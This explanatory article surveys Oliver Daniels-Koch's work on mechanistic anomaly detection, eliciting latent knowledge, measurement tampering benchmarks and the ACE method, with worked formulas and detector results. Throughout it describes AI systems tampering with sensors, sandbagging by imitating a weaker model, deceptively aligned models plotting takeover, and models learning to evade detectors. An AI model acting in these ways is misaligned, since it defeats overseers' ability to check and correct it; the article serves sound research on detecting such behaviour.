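# Oliver Daniels-Koch on mechanistic anomaly detection and catching model misbehavior

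## What problem is Oliver Daniels-Koch trying to solve?

Oliver Daniels-Koch, whose later work appears under the name Oliver Daniels, is a computer science PhD student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He works on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. He is particularly worried that a model can give a good-looking output for bad reasons, and that a person who sees only the output cannot tell.

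In November 2022, Daniels-Koch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments of its behavior. The same person may be reliable on one part of a task and unreliable on another, so how far to trust a judgment depends on who gave it and what it was about. They formalized this problem, added it to an existing benchmark and tested a state-of-the-art algorithm on the modified benchmark.

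In April 2024 he worked with Erik Jenner and Viktor Rehnberg on *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a research agenda that Jenner mostly wrote. Late that year he published "Write Good Enough Code, Quickly", a post of advice on research programming. In September 2025 Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues proposed a way to train several classifiers that fit the same labels but disagree on new data, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. He has been a fellow of MATS, a program that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. There Daniels, Moodley and colleagues stress-tested alignment audits, which are investigations meant to uncover hidden goals or other misalignment in a model.

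In the 2022 paper, the human judge's worst failing is ignorance, and choosing a better judge would help. Since 2024, Daniels-Koch has mostly worked on a worse case, in which every judge who relies on the available evidence reaches the same wrong answer.

### The diamond and the cameras

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a machine-learning model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour. Suppose the owner uses the model to choose among plans for guarding the vault, keeping those for which it predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond.

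Some of the plans the owner keeps are good, because the diamond stays where it is. Others pass because a robber replaces the diamond with a fake, or rigs the cameras to keep showing it after it is gone. The predicted footage is the same either way, and the owner can judge the plans only by that footage.

More training on footage does not help, because training reduces the difference between the footage the model predicts and the footage the cameras record. If a robber hangs a good enough picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the cameras still record a diamond, and a model that predicted a diamond has no error to correct. Training therefore makes the model better at predicting what the cameras will show, even when they have been fooled.

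The owner might instead train the model to answer whether the diamond is in the vault, but he has to supply the training answers by watching the cameras. Suppose he labels 10,000 hours of footage, none of which involves tampering. Two different ways of answering would fit every label. What ARC calls the "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents about the diamond, while the "human simulator" reports what a person looking at the cameras would conclude. The labels therefore don't favor the direct translator, which is the one the owner wants. If the data also includes a few hours of successful tampering, the owner is fooled and labels them "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes", and training penalizes the direct translator for correctly answering "no".

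Buying more cameras would make deception harder, and in many cases that may be enough. It isn't a general solution, though, because some kinds of tampering would leave no trace on any possible sensor, as ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out. Also, an owner who searches over many plans for those with good predicted footage will tend to find whatever produces good footage most easily. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concludes that if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, people may inadvertently build very powerful systems that take creative actions to corrupt them.

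### Asking for the reason

There is some hope, because the model probably has the missing information. Suppose the robber hangs his picture crooked, so that a strip of empty vault shows at the edge, and the model predicts the strip correctly. It is hard to see how it could do so without representing the picture somewhere in its internal computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when its outputs or the available measurements are misleading. In the vault example, that means getting the model to report whether the diamond is there.

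ARC proposes examining the reason for the prediction. The first step is to gather cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and to find the explanation, π, of why the model predicts a diamond in them. The next step is to take a new case in which the model again predicts a diamond and test whether π still accounts for the prediction.

Suppose π is the explanation that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, and a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. π no longer explains why the picture stays the same, because that now depends on the robber having studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in nearly the same way. π would fail even if the replica were correct to the last atom. Ordinarily the atoms stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous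 disturbance to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC finds it plausible to define "not stealing the diamond" as any action that keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

More abstractly, let f be a function from inputs to real numbers that combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a training set D, the value of f varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x\*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but here an input counts as an anomaly only if the model handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is strange.

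The general name for this approach is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). It flags outputs that a model produces for different internal reasons than on trusted data. The approach is attractive because nobody has to understand those reasons. The owner can test whether the explanation π applies without being able to read it. But the approach depends on π, and ARC conceded that it had no adequate notion of "explanation" yet. It also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would prove impossible. The detectors that people have built so far use cruder substitutes for explanations.

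Trusted data are cases known to be free of misbehavior, and untrusted data are cases in which misbehavior may have occurred. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how developers could get trusted data even though good and bad cases look alike. They might first train a system to imitate human demonstrations, and only afterwards optimize it for reward. During the imitation stage, people understand what the system is doing and can rule out tampering. After the optimization, its behavior may be hard to understand, so everything from then on is untrusted. For the vault, the trusted cases would be plans that the guards wrote themselves, and the untrusted ones would be plans that an AI system came up with.

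In measurement tampering, the AI system itself, rather than a robber, alters the measurements used to judge it, so that a bad outcome looks good. ARC sketched a toy example set in a vault. On a grid with walls and pushable rocks, a diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports the weight on it, and two cameras report the color of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push things around for 200 timesteps. Then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. One plan for the robot traps the robber. Another puts diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and lets something with the diamond's weight end up on the plate. Both plans produce the right readings. ARC expected such toy cases to be fairly easy as ELK problems go, because it saw very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator there. It still thought that solving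 one by anomaly detection would be a real advance.

### The map of May 2024

These terms overlap, and people in the field use them loosely. In May 2024 Daniels posted a short note on the forum LessWrong to sort out how they relate. The note, which appears in *All of Oliver Daniels's Comments + Replies*, clarifies other people's ideas. He introduced it with "Nothing new or interesting here" and added that he often lost track of the relationships himself.

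The broadest goal is scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves. ELK is one approach, which aims to use what the model already represents as the source of supervision. The owner of the vault would then consult the predictor instead of a guard.

MAD is one approach to ELK, and concept extrapolation is another. Concept extrapolation means carrying an intended concept from labeled data to new, unlabeled data on which several concepts that fitted the labels give different answers. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the cameras show a diamond" match on all the labeled footage but differ when a robber arrives. MAD looks for a change in how the model computes its answer, while concept extrapolation tries to identify the competing concepts themselves.

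Daniels and colleagues made this precise in the 2025 paper, where they assume a labeled source distribution and an unlabeled target distribution. On the source distribution, the intended concept and every rival concept have a correlation of exactly 1 with the label. On the target distribution, the correlations between concepts fall below 1. The error that matters is a classifier's error on the target distribution, measured against the intended concept, but it can't be estimated directly without labels. Error on the source distribution is easy to estimate but doesn't help, because a classifier that has learned the wrong concept can score perfectly there. They call the intended concept "fundamentally underspecified" in this situation. They propose learning a set of rival concepts and letting a person pick the right one with a small number of labels from the target distribution.

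Measurement tampering detection is a narrower problem than ELK. It assumes there are several measurements, such as the two cameras and the pressure plate, that together would be good enough to judge the outcome if nobody tampered with them.

Part of the reason for focusing on a narrower case is a worry that Daniels raised soon after the map. MAD compares new cases with trusted ones, but a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, would already be acting for misaligned reasons on the trusted data. If it later acted for the same reasons on untrusted data, a detector would find nothing unusual. Replying to himself, Daniels decided that he was mostly right but that his framing was confused. He thought it was better to build detectors that flag every abnormal reason, including deception, and then reduce the false alarms. Tampering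 detection avoids some of the difficulty because it requires explaining the predicted measurement, not the model's motive. On trusted data, the reason for that prediction is more or less known: the cameras show a diamond because there is one.

He was less settled on why tampering should be easier to catch than other failures. At first he attributed it to the structure of the problem, which has several independent measurements. Later he leaned towards a simpler explanation, that tampering will be easier to spot than, say, sycophancy (a model telling people what they want to hear), both by inspecting the model's internals and with an anomaly detector. He called this a "flimsier argument" and expected it to hold less well when the tampering is subtle. That limitation matters because a capable system would presumably tamper subtly.

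He also revised the taxonomy, expanding scalable oversight to include AI control, which is the attempt to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. He warned that taxonomies are "brittle and can be counterproductive".

### Why he works on it

One reason he gives for this work is that time may be short. In June 2024 he read *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was close. Daniels wrote afterwards that AGI was "very plausibly (55%?) happening within this decade", and that he needed to get serious about contributing within the next two years. He also found the essay rather self-aggrandizing, and was wary of stories that feed a reader's sense of his own importance.

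The other reason concerns who can usefully help. In December 2024 Daniels replied to a complaint that the field has no good route for people to work on the "hard problem" of alignment. He agreed that this was unfortunate, but argued that there was still plenty of useful work within reach of science and engineering people from average universities, "a group I count myself among". He imagined one such person who gives up on ELK and goes into technical governance, and another who makes incremental progress on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He said explicitly that his argument depends on "moderate" models of existential risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain unless the hard problem is solved has little reason to accept it, and he granted that the present system systematically neglects that problem. His own work falls somewhere in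 between. ELK is among the hardest problems in alignment, but benchmarks and detectors are the parts of it where a PhD student can make measurable progress.

He gave no new number for AGI in his more recent comments. In one undated remark, later than the 55% estimate, he admitted he had been confused about what people meant when they said that trend lines pointed to AGI by 2027. His newest comments, from 2026, are mostly about training techniques. One of them raises a version of the vault problem that involves sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A common countermeasure is to train the suspect model on answers from a weaker model that people trust. Daniels pointed out that if the strong model then performs exactly as well as the weak one, it could still be sandbagging, because it may have learned to simulate a weaker model's performance. As with the 10,000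 hours of footage, the training data fit both explanations. He suggested letting the weak model think for a very long time before it answers, until its answers are about as good as the strong model's would be if it were trying but not thinking for long. Simulating a weaker model would then no longer fit the data. He added that this stops working once the gap between the two models is large enough, though he thought the gap might not be that large on many tasks.

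## Can a detector flag unusual reasons without understanding them?

The simplest detectors use statistics in place of the explanation π. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To build a detector, a researcher runs the network on trusted cases, records the activations at some layer, and fits a simple statistical model to them, often a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For each new case, she measures how far the activations lie from the trusted ones and flags the case if the distance exceeds a threshold, which she can do without knowing what any activation stands for.

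A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how activations vary together. If the trusted activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of a new case x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose there are only two activations, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted data, and with a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes d² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19. The point (1, 1) scores 0.2 / 0.19, or about 1, while the point (1, −1) scores 3.8 / 0.19 = 20. Neither point is unusual on either axis alone, since every value is one standard deviation from the mean. But a and b normally rise and fall together, and at (1, −1) a is above its mean while b is below. If the trusted data are Gaussian, only about 1 trusted case in 22,000 scores 20 or higher.

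In the vault, activation a might track whether the diamond is there and activation b whether the cameras show one. They would agree on trusted data and differ when someone tampers with the cameras. But harmless changes can also make activations that usually move together diverge, and the distance doesn't distinguish these changes from tampering.

### Benchmarks before definitions

In April 2024, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch argued in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* for testing detectors like this one without waiting for ARC to define a "reason". Each task they specified has a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may train on untrusted inputs, but without labels showing which are anomalous, because those labels would make the task ordinary supervised learning.

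One proposed benchmark was backdoor detection, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the input, and the detector must decide whether a given input contains the trigger. This looked more tractable than recovering the trigger from the model. But a backdoored model is trained to misbehave, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it will misbehave without such training. For example, fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defense against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a scheming model, whose trusted data is just its normal training data. The agenda therefore also suggested testing detectors on adversarial examples, spurious correlations that stop holding, and harder tampering tasks.

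One method it proposed was to look for anomalies in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active, ideally interpretable, features. Another was to search for any explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, and to flag the input if the search finds one. The three also wanted to know whether a model trained against a detector would stop tampering or learn to evade the detector.

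Benchmarks appealed partly because they give a score without anyone having to judge whether a person "understands" the model. The main doubt was that benchmarks with known answers might all be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell. A reader suggested the example of an attacker who finds a string of odd text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. This seems a clear case of an unusual reason, but the reply pointed out that when the right answer happens to be 170, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributed.

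### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, on questions that each mention a character. The models learned to answer correctly for characters like "Alice" and to use a fixed but faulty rule for characters like "Bob". Bob's rule is sometimes right, so both methods can produce the same answer. They trained the detectors on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the detectors could tell Alice from Bob on hard ones.

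An earlier version of the test had been too easy. EleutherAI, the AI research group behind this work, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But that version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the prompt didn't mention Alice. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and kept the names in the trusted data separate from those in the test. With these changes, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did no better than before on all but one dataset, and often did much worse.

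With the new names, that detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. No detector trained only on trusted data averaged more than 0.852 on Mistral or 0.762 on Llama. Scores rose to 0.936 and 0.791 when a detector also used the whole unlabeled test set to find directions in which it varied more than the trusted data. That method is useful for improving a filter as examples accumulate, but not for catching the first attempt.

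Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the mean and the best AUROC that Johnston and colleagues found on four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
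| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Some of the detectors' failures on Llama happened because the model had barely learned to treat Bob differently. But the detectors also did badly on Population and Sentiment, where Llama had learned the difference. Population is also flawed because the correct answer was "true" on all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, though the detectors did well on Mistral despite the same imbalance.

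A better explanation is that the detectors work when the activations for Alice and Bob happen to lie far apart. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between the centers of the two sets of activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI had seen a similar pattern in plots of Mistral's activations. On Population, the direction of greatest variation at layer 16 separated Alice from Bob. On Sentiment, the two were not separated at that layer and were only slightly separated by layer 28.

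Changing the detector did not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts SAE features never seen on trusted data. On Llama, the SAE detectors averaged 0.729 and 0.737, slightly below the Mahalanobis detector on raw activations, so this trial did not support the agenda's suggestion that SAEs might help. The trial was not decisive, because the SAEs had been trained on the original model rather than the fine-tuned one. Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, gave more independent signals but performed worse overall, and simply combining them with activations did not help.

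One mildly encouraging result comes from the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral. It scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ, so it was not just reacting to wrong answers. But it may have been reacting to something Bob-like names have in common rather than to Bob's way of reasoning, and these scores don't show which.

### Counting surprise

In November 2024, Daniels-Koch tried to connect ARC's theory of explanations to methods people could run. He called his account tentative and warned readers not to take it as ARC's view.

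The theory relies on a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm G that estimates a mathematical quantity Y from a set of arguments, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). Without arguments, G treats the parts of a calculation as independent. If Y is the average product of the two activations from before, this gives an estimate of E[a]E[b] = 0. Adding an argument about their covariance raises the estimate to E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) = 0.9, the correct value.

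Since one can always add more arguments, there has to be some way to tell which are worth having. ARC suggested surprise accounting, which looks for the π that minimizes

S(Y, π) = S(Y | π) + S(π).

S(Y | π) is the surprise left in the network's behavior once the argument is known. If the estimator gives a probability distribution, this can be the average of −log p(y) over the network's actual outputs. S(π) is the surprise in the argument itself, and it is much less clear how to measure that. Daniels-Koch distinguished three notions.

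Description length is the number of bits needed to write the argument down. When the argument is a list of covariances to track, that is the length of the list, so the example costs 1 bit. Information gain measures how much the argument changes the predicted distribution of the activations:

S(π) = E[log (p(x) / q(x))],

where p is the distribution with the argument and q the one without it. For two Gaussian activations with correlation 0.9, this comes to −½ log₂(1 − 0.81), or about 1.2 bits. The two notions therefore disagree even on this tiny example. They do agree on ARC's original one, a circuit of AND and OR gates, where learning that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit either way. Daniels-Koch made many attempts to prove a general relationship and failed, which left him "skeptical (and very confused)" about whether information gain is a reasonable measure.

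His third notion, computational cost, is the amount of work needed to run the estimator with the given arguments. It guards against a kind of cheating. An estimator could have a switch that makes it run the circuit on every input and report the average. Flipping the switch takes 1 bit and removes all surprise from the output, but it explains nothing. Computational cost includes the work of all those runs.

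The detector first finds arguments π under which the estimated average loss on trusted data, G(E[L(x, M(x))] | π), is low, where M is the model and L measures its error. It then uses the same arguments to estimate the loss on a new case, G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | π). If that estimate is high, the arguments that explained the model's success on trusted data do not explain its success on the new case, and the detector flags the case.

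Daniels-Koch fitted two existing methods into this scheme. In activation modeling, one starts with a Gaussian over the inputs, computes how the first layer transforms it, approximates the result with another Gaussian, and continues layer by layer. The arguments specify which covariances to keep. A new case can be scored by how improbable its activations are, summed over the layers, Σᵢ −log Pᵢ(xᵢ\*). For a Gaussian, −log P is d²/2 plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance. So if one fits each Gaussian directly to recorded activations, instead of deriving it from the layer before, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis detector. But the layers are then no longer connected, and the intermediate activations play no part in explaining the output.

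Deriving each layer's model from the previous layer's has a different weakness, because it loses information about earlier computations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated function h(x) and the next checks whether the result equals h(x). The answer is always yes, but if the Gaussian can't capture h, the second layer's model gives yes and no equal probability.

The other method is causal scrubbing, which researchers developed to test claims about which parts of a network matter. They feed the supposedly unimportant parts a different input and check whether the network still performs. Daniels-Koch split the network into its T paths from input to output, each with its own copy of the input. By default every path gets a separate random example from the dataset D. An argument sorts the paths into blocks. One block receives the real input, and each of the other k blocks shares a random one.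 The information gain is then

S(π) = (T − k) log |D|.

With four paths and 1,024 examples, each path counts for 10 bits, so an argument that uses the real input for two paths and separate random inputs for the other two comes to 20 bits. To score a new case, the detector runs the network with the same replacements. If the network performs badly, the case depended on paths treated as unimportant in the argument.

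This makes causal scrubbing easy to apply to individual cases, and it tests the network's causal structure directly. It also takes far more computation. Daniels-Koch counted roughly how many layer evaluations each method needs per change of argument in a network of n layers. Derived activation modeling needs n, activation modeling fitted to N samples needs nN, and causal scrubbing with N random replacements needs |D| × T × n × N, where |D| is the number of examples and T is the number of paths. With 10 layers, N = 100, 1,000 examples and 1,024 paths, the counts are 10, 1,000 and about a billion. He noted that T × n overstates the computation in one pass, but T grows exponentially with the number of layers.

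He also found a way the whole scheme could miss an anomaly. Suppose a network has one component that is enough to produce the right answer, a second that interferes with it, and a third that cancels the interference. The simplest explanation includes only the first component. If a fourth component does the canceling on a new input, the network has reached its answer in a new way, but the first component still explains the answer, so the detector doesn't flag it. To catch this anomaly, the explanation would have to include the interference, even though leaving it out makes the explanation both shorter and more accurate.

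### When the motive never changes

In May 2024, Daniels-Koch worried that a deceptive model may have the same motive on trusted data as everywhere else, a problem that even a perfect account of reasons would not solve. A power-seeking model might give helpful answers in training to get deployed, then sabotage its developers in pursuit of the same goal. A former ARC researcher later made the same objection and added that the trusted data might already contain small, invisible acts of subversion by the model.

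The model's beliefs might change, however. According to the April 2024 agenda, part of the explanation for a model's output during an attempted takeover is that it now thinks it can succeed, which it never thought in training. Whether that counts as a new reason depends on how finely one divides reasons. The former ARC researcher saw no guarantee that any way of dividing them would catch the takeover attempt without also causing many false alarms.

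Daniels-Koch proposes tracking the reasons for the measurements instead of the agent's motives. This is a partial answer because it covers only misbehavior that keeps the measurements looking good. A model that no longer expects anyone to stop it can take the diamond without tampering with the cameras.

False alarms are a problem for tampering detection too. The former ARC researcher imagined a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond, and an AI guard that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for an unusual reason, so a detector might flag it. The researcher expected false alarms whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases. Without a working algorithm, nobody could find out who was right.

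ARC had an idea for separating tampering from harmless novelty. If you delete half the actions from an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. If you do the same to a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty vault. The critic's best counterexample is a robber who also tampers with cameras. If an honest plan protects both cameras, deleting half its actions would leave one of them to the robber, and the plan would look like tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

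The critic also argued that a realistic model can't be explained from its weights alone, because its success depends partly on regularities in the world. The respondent from ARC's side eventually conceded that any realistic application has to deal with this. The respondent still thought it was easier to work out what an explanation is in purely mathematical cases first, but now favored working on both in parallel to some extent.

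### ARC's new target

In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behavior at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out this goal. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

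ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that this kind of knowledge is always enough to keep up with sampling. For any network M there should be a short explanation π that lets an estimator G, in the time it takes to run about 1/ε² samples, achieve

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the error expected from sampling. The random context c prevents π from simply containing the answer. G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked, and its structure gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. The estimator must then return 100/2ⁿ. A sampler would return 1, because sampling extrapolates from the inputs checked to the rest.

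A fitted Gaussian isn't mechanistic by this standard. In a 2026 overview from ARC, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, illustrates the rule by saying that one must never assume two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 sampled inputs. The Mahalanobis detector depends on that assumption.

ARC has made progress on the new goal for simple networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), its method used about as much computation as N random samples and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. For N = 1 million, that is a one-in-100-million event, which would probably never appear in a million samples. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no learned misbehavior to find. For trained networks, ARC claimed only partial progress in 2025, on two-layer networks in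 which only the second layer had been trained.

Anomaly detection has become less central. ARC's overview lists it as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner". The overview's author thinks the hope behind it sounds sensible when stated in English but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He doesn't believe anyone at ARC can explain how it would work.

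ARC's executive director, who returned to the job in the summer of 2026, still wants to use explanations to detect misalignment. *Returning to ARC* describes the program as two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He considers the first very likely and the second less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

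## Can tampering be caught by training classifiers to disagree?

Redwood Research took a more practical route than ARC. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* provides four text datasets for testing tampering detectors. Each input comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. On the trusted data, every measurement matches the true answer. The untrusted data also include "fake positives", where every measurement is positive although the outcome is bad. The detector has no access to the true answers for the untrusted data. It has to rank real positives above fake ones, and is scored by AUROC.

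One dataset represents the vault as short Python programs, each starting with a list that holds a diamond. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. Three measurements then report the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and always prints "Diamond". The robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements pass. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, and 35% are negative on every measurement. The measurements conflict in the other 15%.

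For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analyzing the transactions. In some stories the AI fakes the website instead of earning the money. Redwood also included stories in which the AI tries to earn real money by hacking or forgery, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging crime.

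The remaining two datasets are less like real tampering. In one, the task is to detect whether the last editing instruction in a list applies to a text, when other instructions may cause similar edits. In the other, the task is to detect whether a program that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might instead double the first, which would pass if the only tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

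### Traces of failed attempts

Redwood gave two reasons why tampering might be easier to detect than misleading output in general. One is that failed tampering can leave contradictory measurements, such as two cameras showing different things, while a failed honest plan does not. ARC's idea of deleting half of a plan's actions relies on the same difference. Contradictory measurements are therefore a sign of tampering, and a detector might learn from failed attempts to recognize successful ones.

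The other reason is the hope behind MAD, that a model predicts real and faked agreement between the measurements in different ways. Redwood called its view that tampering may be easier to detect "quite speculative" and was not sure that the idea of failed attempts leaving evidence was fully coherent.

Redwood's most promising method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed tampering attempts. A researcher first trains a language model to predict the measurements. She then freezes the model and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate untrusted cases with contradictory measurements from trusted cases. Finally, she applies the probe to cases where every measurement is positive and flags those that the probe groups with the failed attempts.

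In Redwood's tests, this method scored 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories. It also beat the simple baselines on the editing task, but no method clearly beat them on program correctness. Neither the editing dataset nor the program correctness dataset contains clear traces of failed tampering. A buggy program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so contradictory test results are weak evidence of it.

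### How much would a tampering detector help?

Daniels-Koch reviewed the benchmark in January 2025. He thought it didn't clearly distinguish measurement tampering from specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated goal without doing what its designer wanted. Redwood acknowledged that tampering could count as specification gaming, depending on how precisely the reward is defined. Daniels-Koch replied that it was then unclear what made tampering special, or in what sense the measurements were robust. For example, the benchmark counts the faulty adding function as a fake positive, even though nobody interfered with its tests, which were just too weak to catch the error.

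He also thought Redwood had overstated how much a tampering detector would achieve. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* claims that detection would solve a practical form of ELK in nearly all cases, if people could measure the outcome robustly when nobody tampered. Daniels-Koch doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks people want AI to do.

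Redwood had already conceded part of this. Its favorable example is a power plant run by AI, where the main failures are concrete and appear quickly, such as generating no electricity and hacking the meters. Its unfavorable example is alignment research, where people may be unable to recognize good work until they have a complete solution. The disagreement is about how many important tasks resemble the power plant. Daniels-Koch's doubt seems well founded for research and other work that people judge mainly by reading it, because it is hard to see what would serve as the second camera.

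He had been uneasy about this since at least 2024, when he asked in *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, whether human or AI feedback counts as a robust measurement. If it doesn't, he wanted to know which important applications remain. If it does, he wasn't sure the arguments that tampering is easier to detect still hold.

The thread also lists three possible uses from a conversation with Erik Jenner. The most ambitious is to predict many signs that things are going well, such as people reporting that they are happy, and reward an AI for actions that improve them without tampering. A more modest use is to train the AI with another method of supervision, such as debate, and penalize it for tampering with safety measurements, like checks that the software on its server is intact. The least demanding is to use the detector as an alarm that stops the system. According to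 one reply in the thread, detection is useful whenever harm would normally show up in the measurements but an AI can hide it. Detection would not help with harm that appears too late to measure or that people could never understand.

Despite these doubts, Daniels-Koch considered tampering an important problem and thought the benchmark was useful for testing methods against reward hacking and methods for scalable oversight. Researchers from different subfields could compare their methods on the same language-model tasks, and he was disappointed that few had done so. The paper had only two citations when he wrote his review, and he suggested that a formal definition and less convoluted datasets would have helped. He had found the benchmark somewhat useful and planned to include results on it in a forthcoming paper.

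### How ACE works

In 2024 Daniels-Koch had already sketched how concept extrapolation might catch tampering. The method would train several different probes on the untrusted data and keep the one that predicts positive measurements least often. That probe should track whether the diamond is really there, because it classifies fake positives as negative.

It is difficult to get the probes to learn different concepts. Neural networks tend to learn whichever feature is easiest, and training several of them usually produces the same solution each time. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place, so a classifier could learn to recognize the drain instead of the disease. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that the intended feature and another feature are linked in the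 training data but the link fails on new data. The correlation is complete if every training example fits it, as with the labeled footage of the vault.

Daniels and colleagues called their method ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. In their experiments it trains two classifiers, and the total loss is

L = L_source + λ L_disagreement,

where λ sets how much the disagreement counts. The source loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers on the labeled data, and both classifiers have to keep it low.

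For the disagreement loss, ACE considers the ways in which the two classifiers can give different answers. In group (0,1), the first says no and the second says yes. In group (1,0), which the paper misprints, it is the other way round. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the classifiers give to "yes" on some unlabeled case. The probability that the case belongs to group (0,1) is then (1 − p₁)p₂, and if ACE selects the case for that group, its loss is

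−log[(1 − p₁)p₂].

If p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.9, the probability of group (0,1) is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the loss is 0.46. Training reduces the loss by pushing p₁ towards 0 and p₂ towards 1, which makes the classifiers disagree more confidently.

ACE does this only for the k unlabeled cases with the highest probability of belonging to the group. To set k, someone has to estimate a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabeled cases on which the true concepts disagree. With 1,000 unlabeled cases, a bound of 0.1 and only group (0,1) in use, ACE selects the 100 cases with the highest probabilities. The other 900 add nothing to the disagreement loss, so the classifiers can agree on them.

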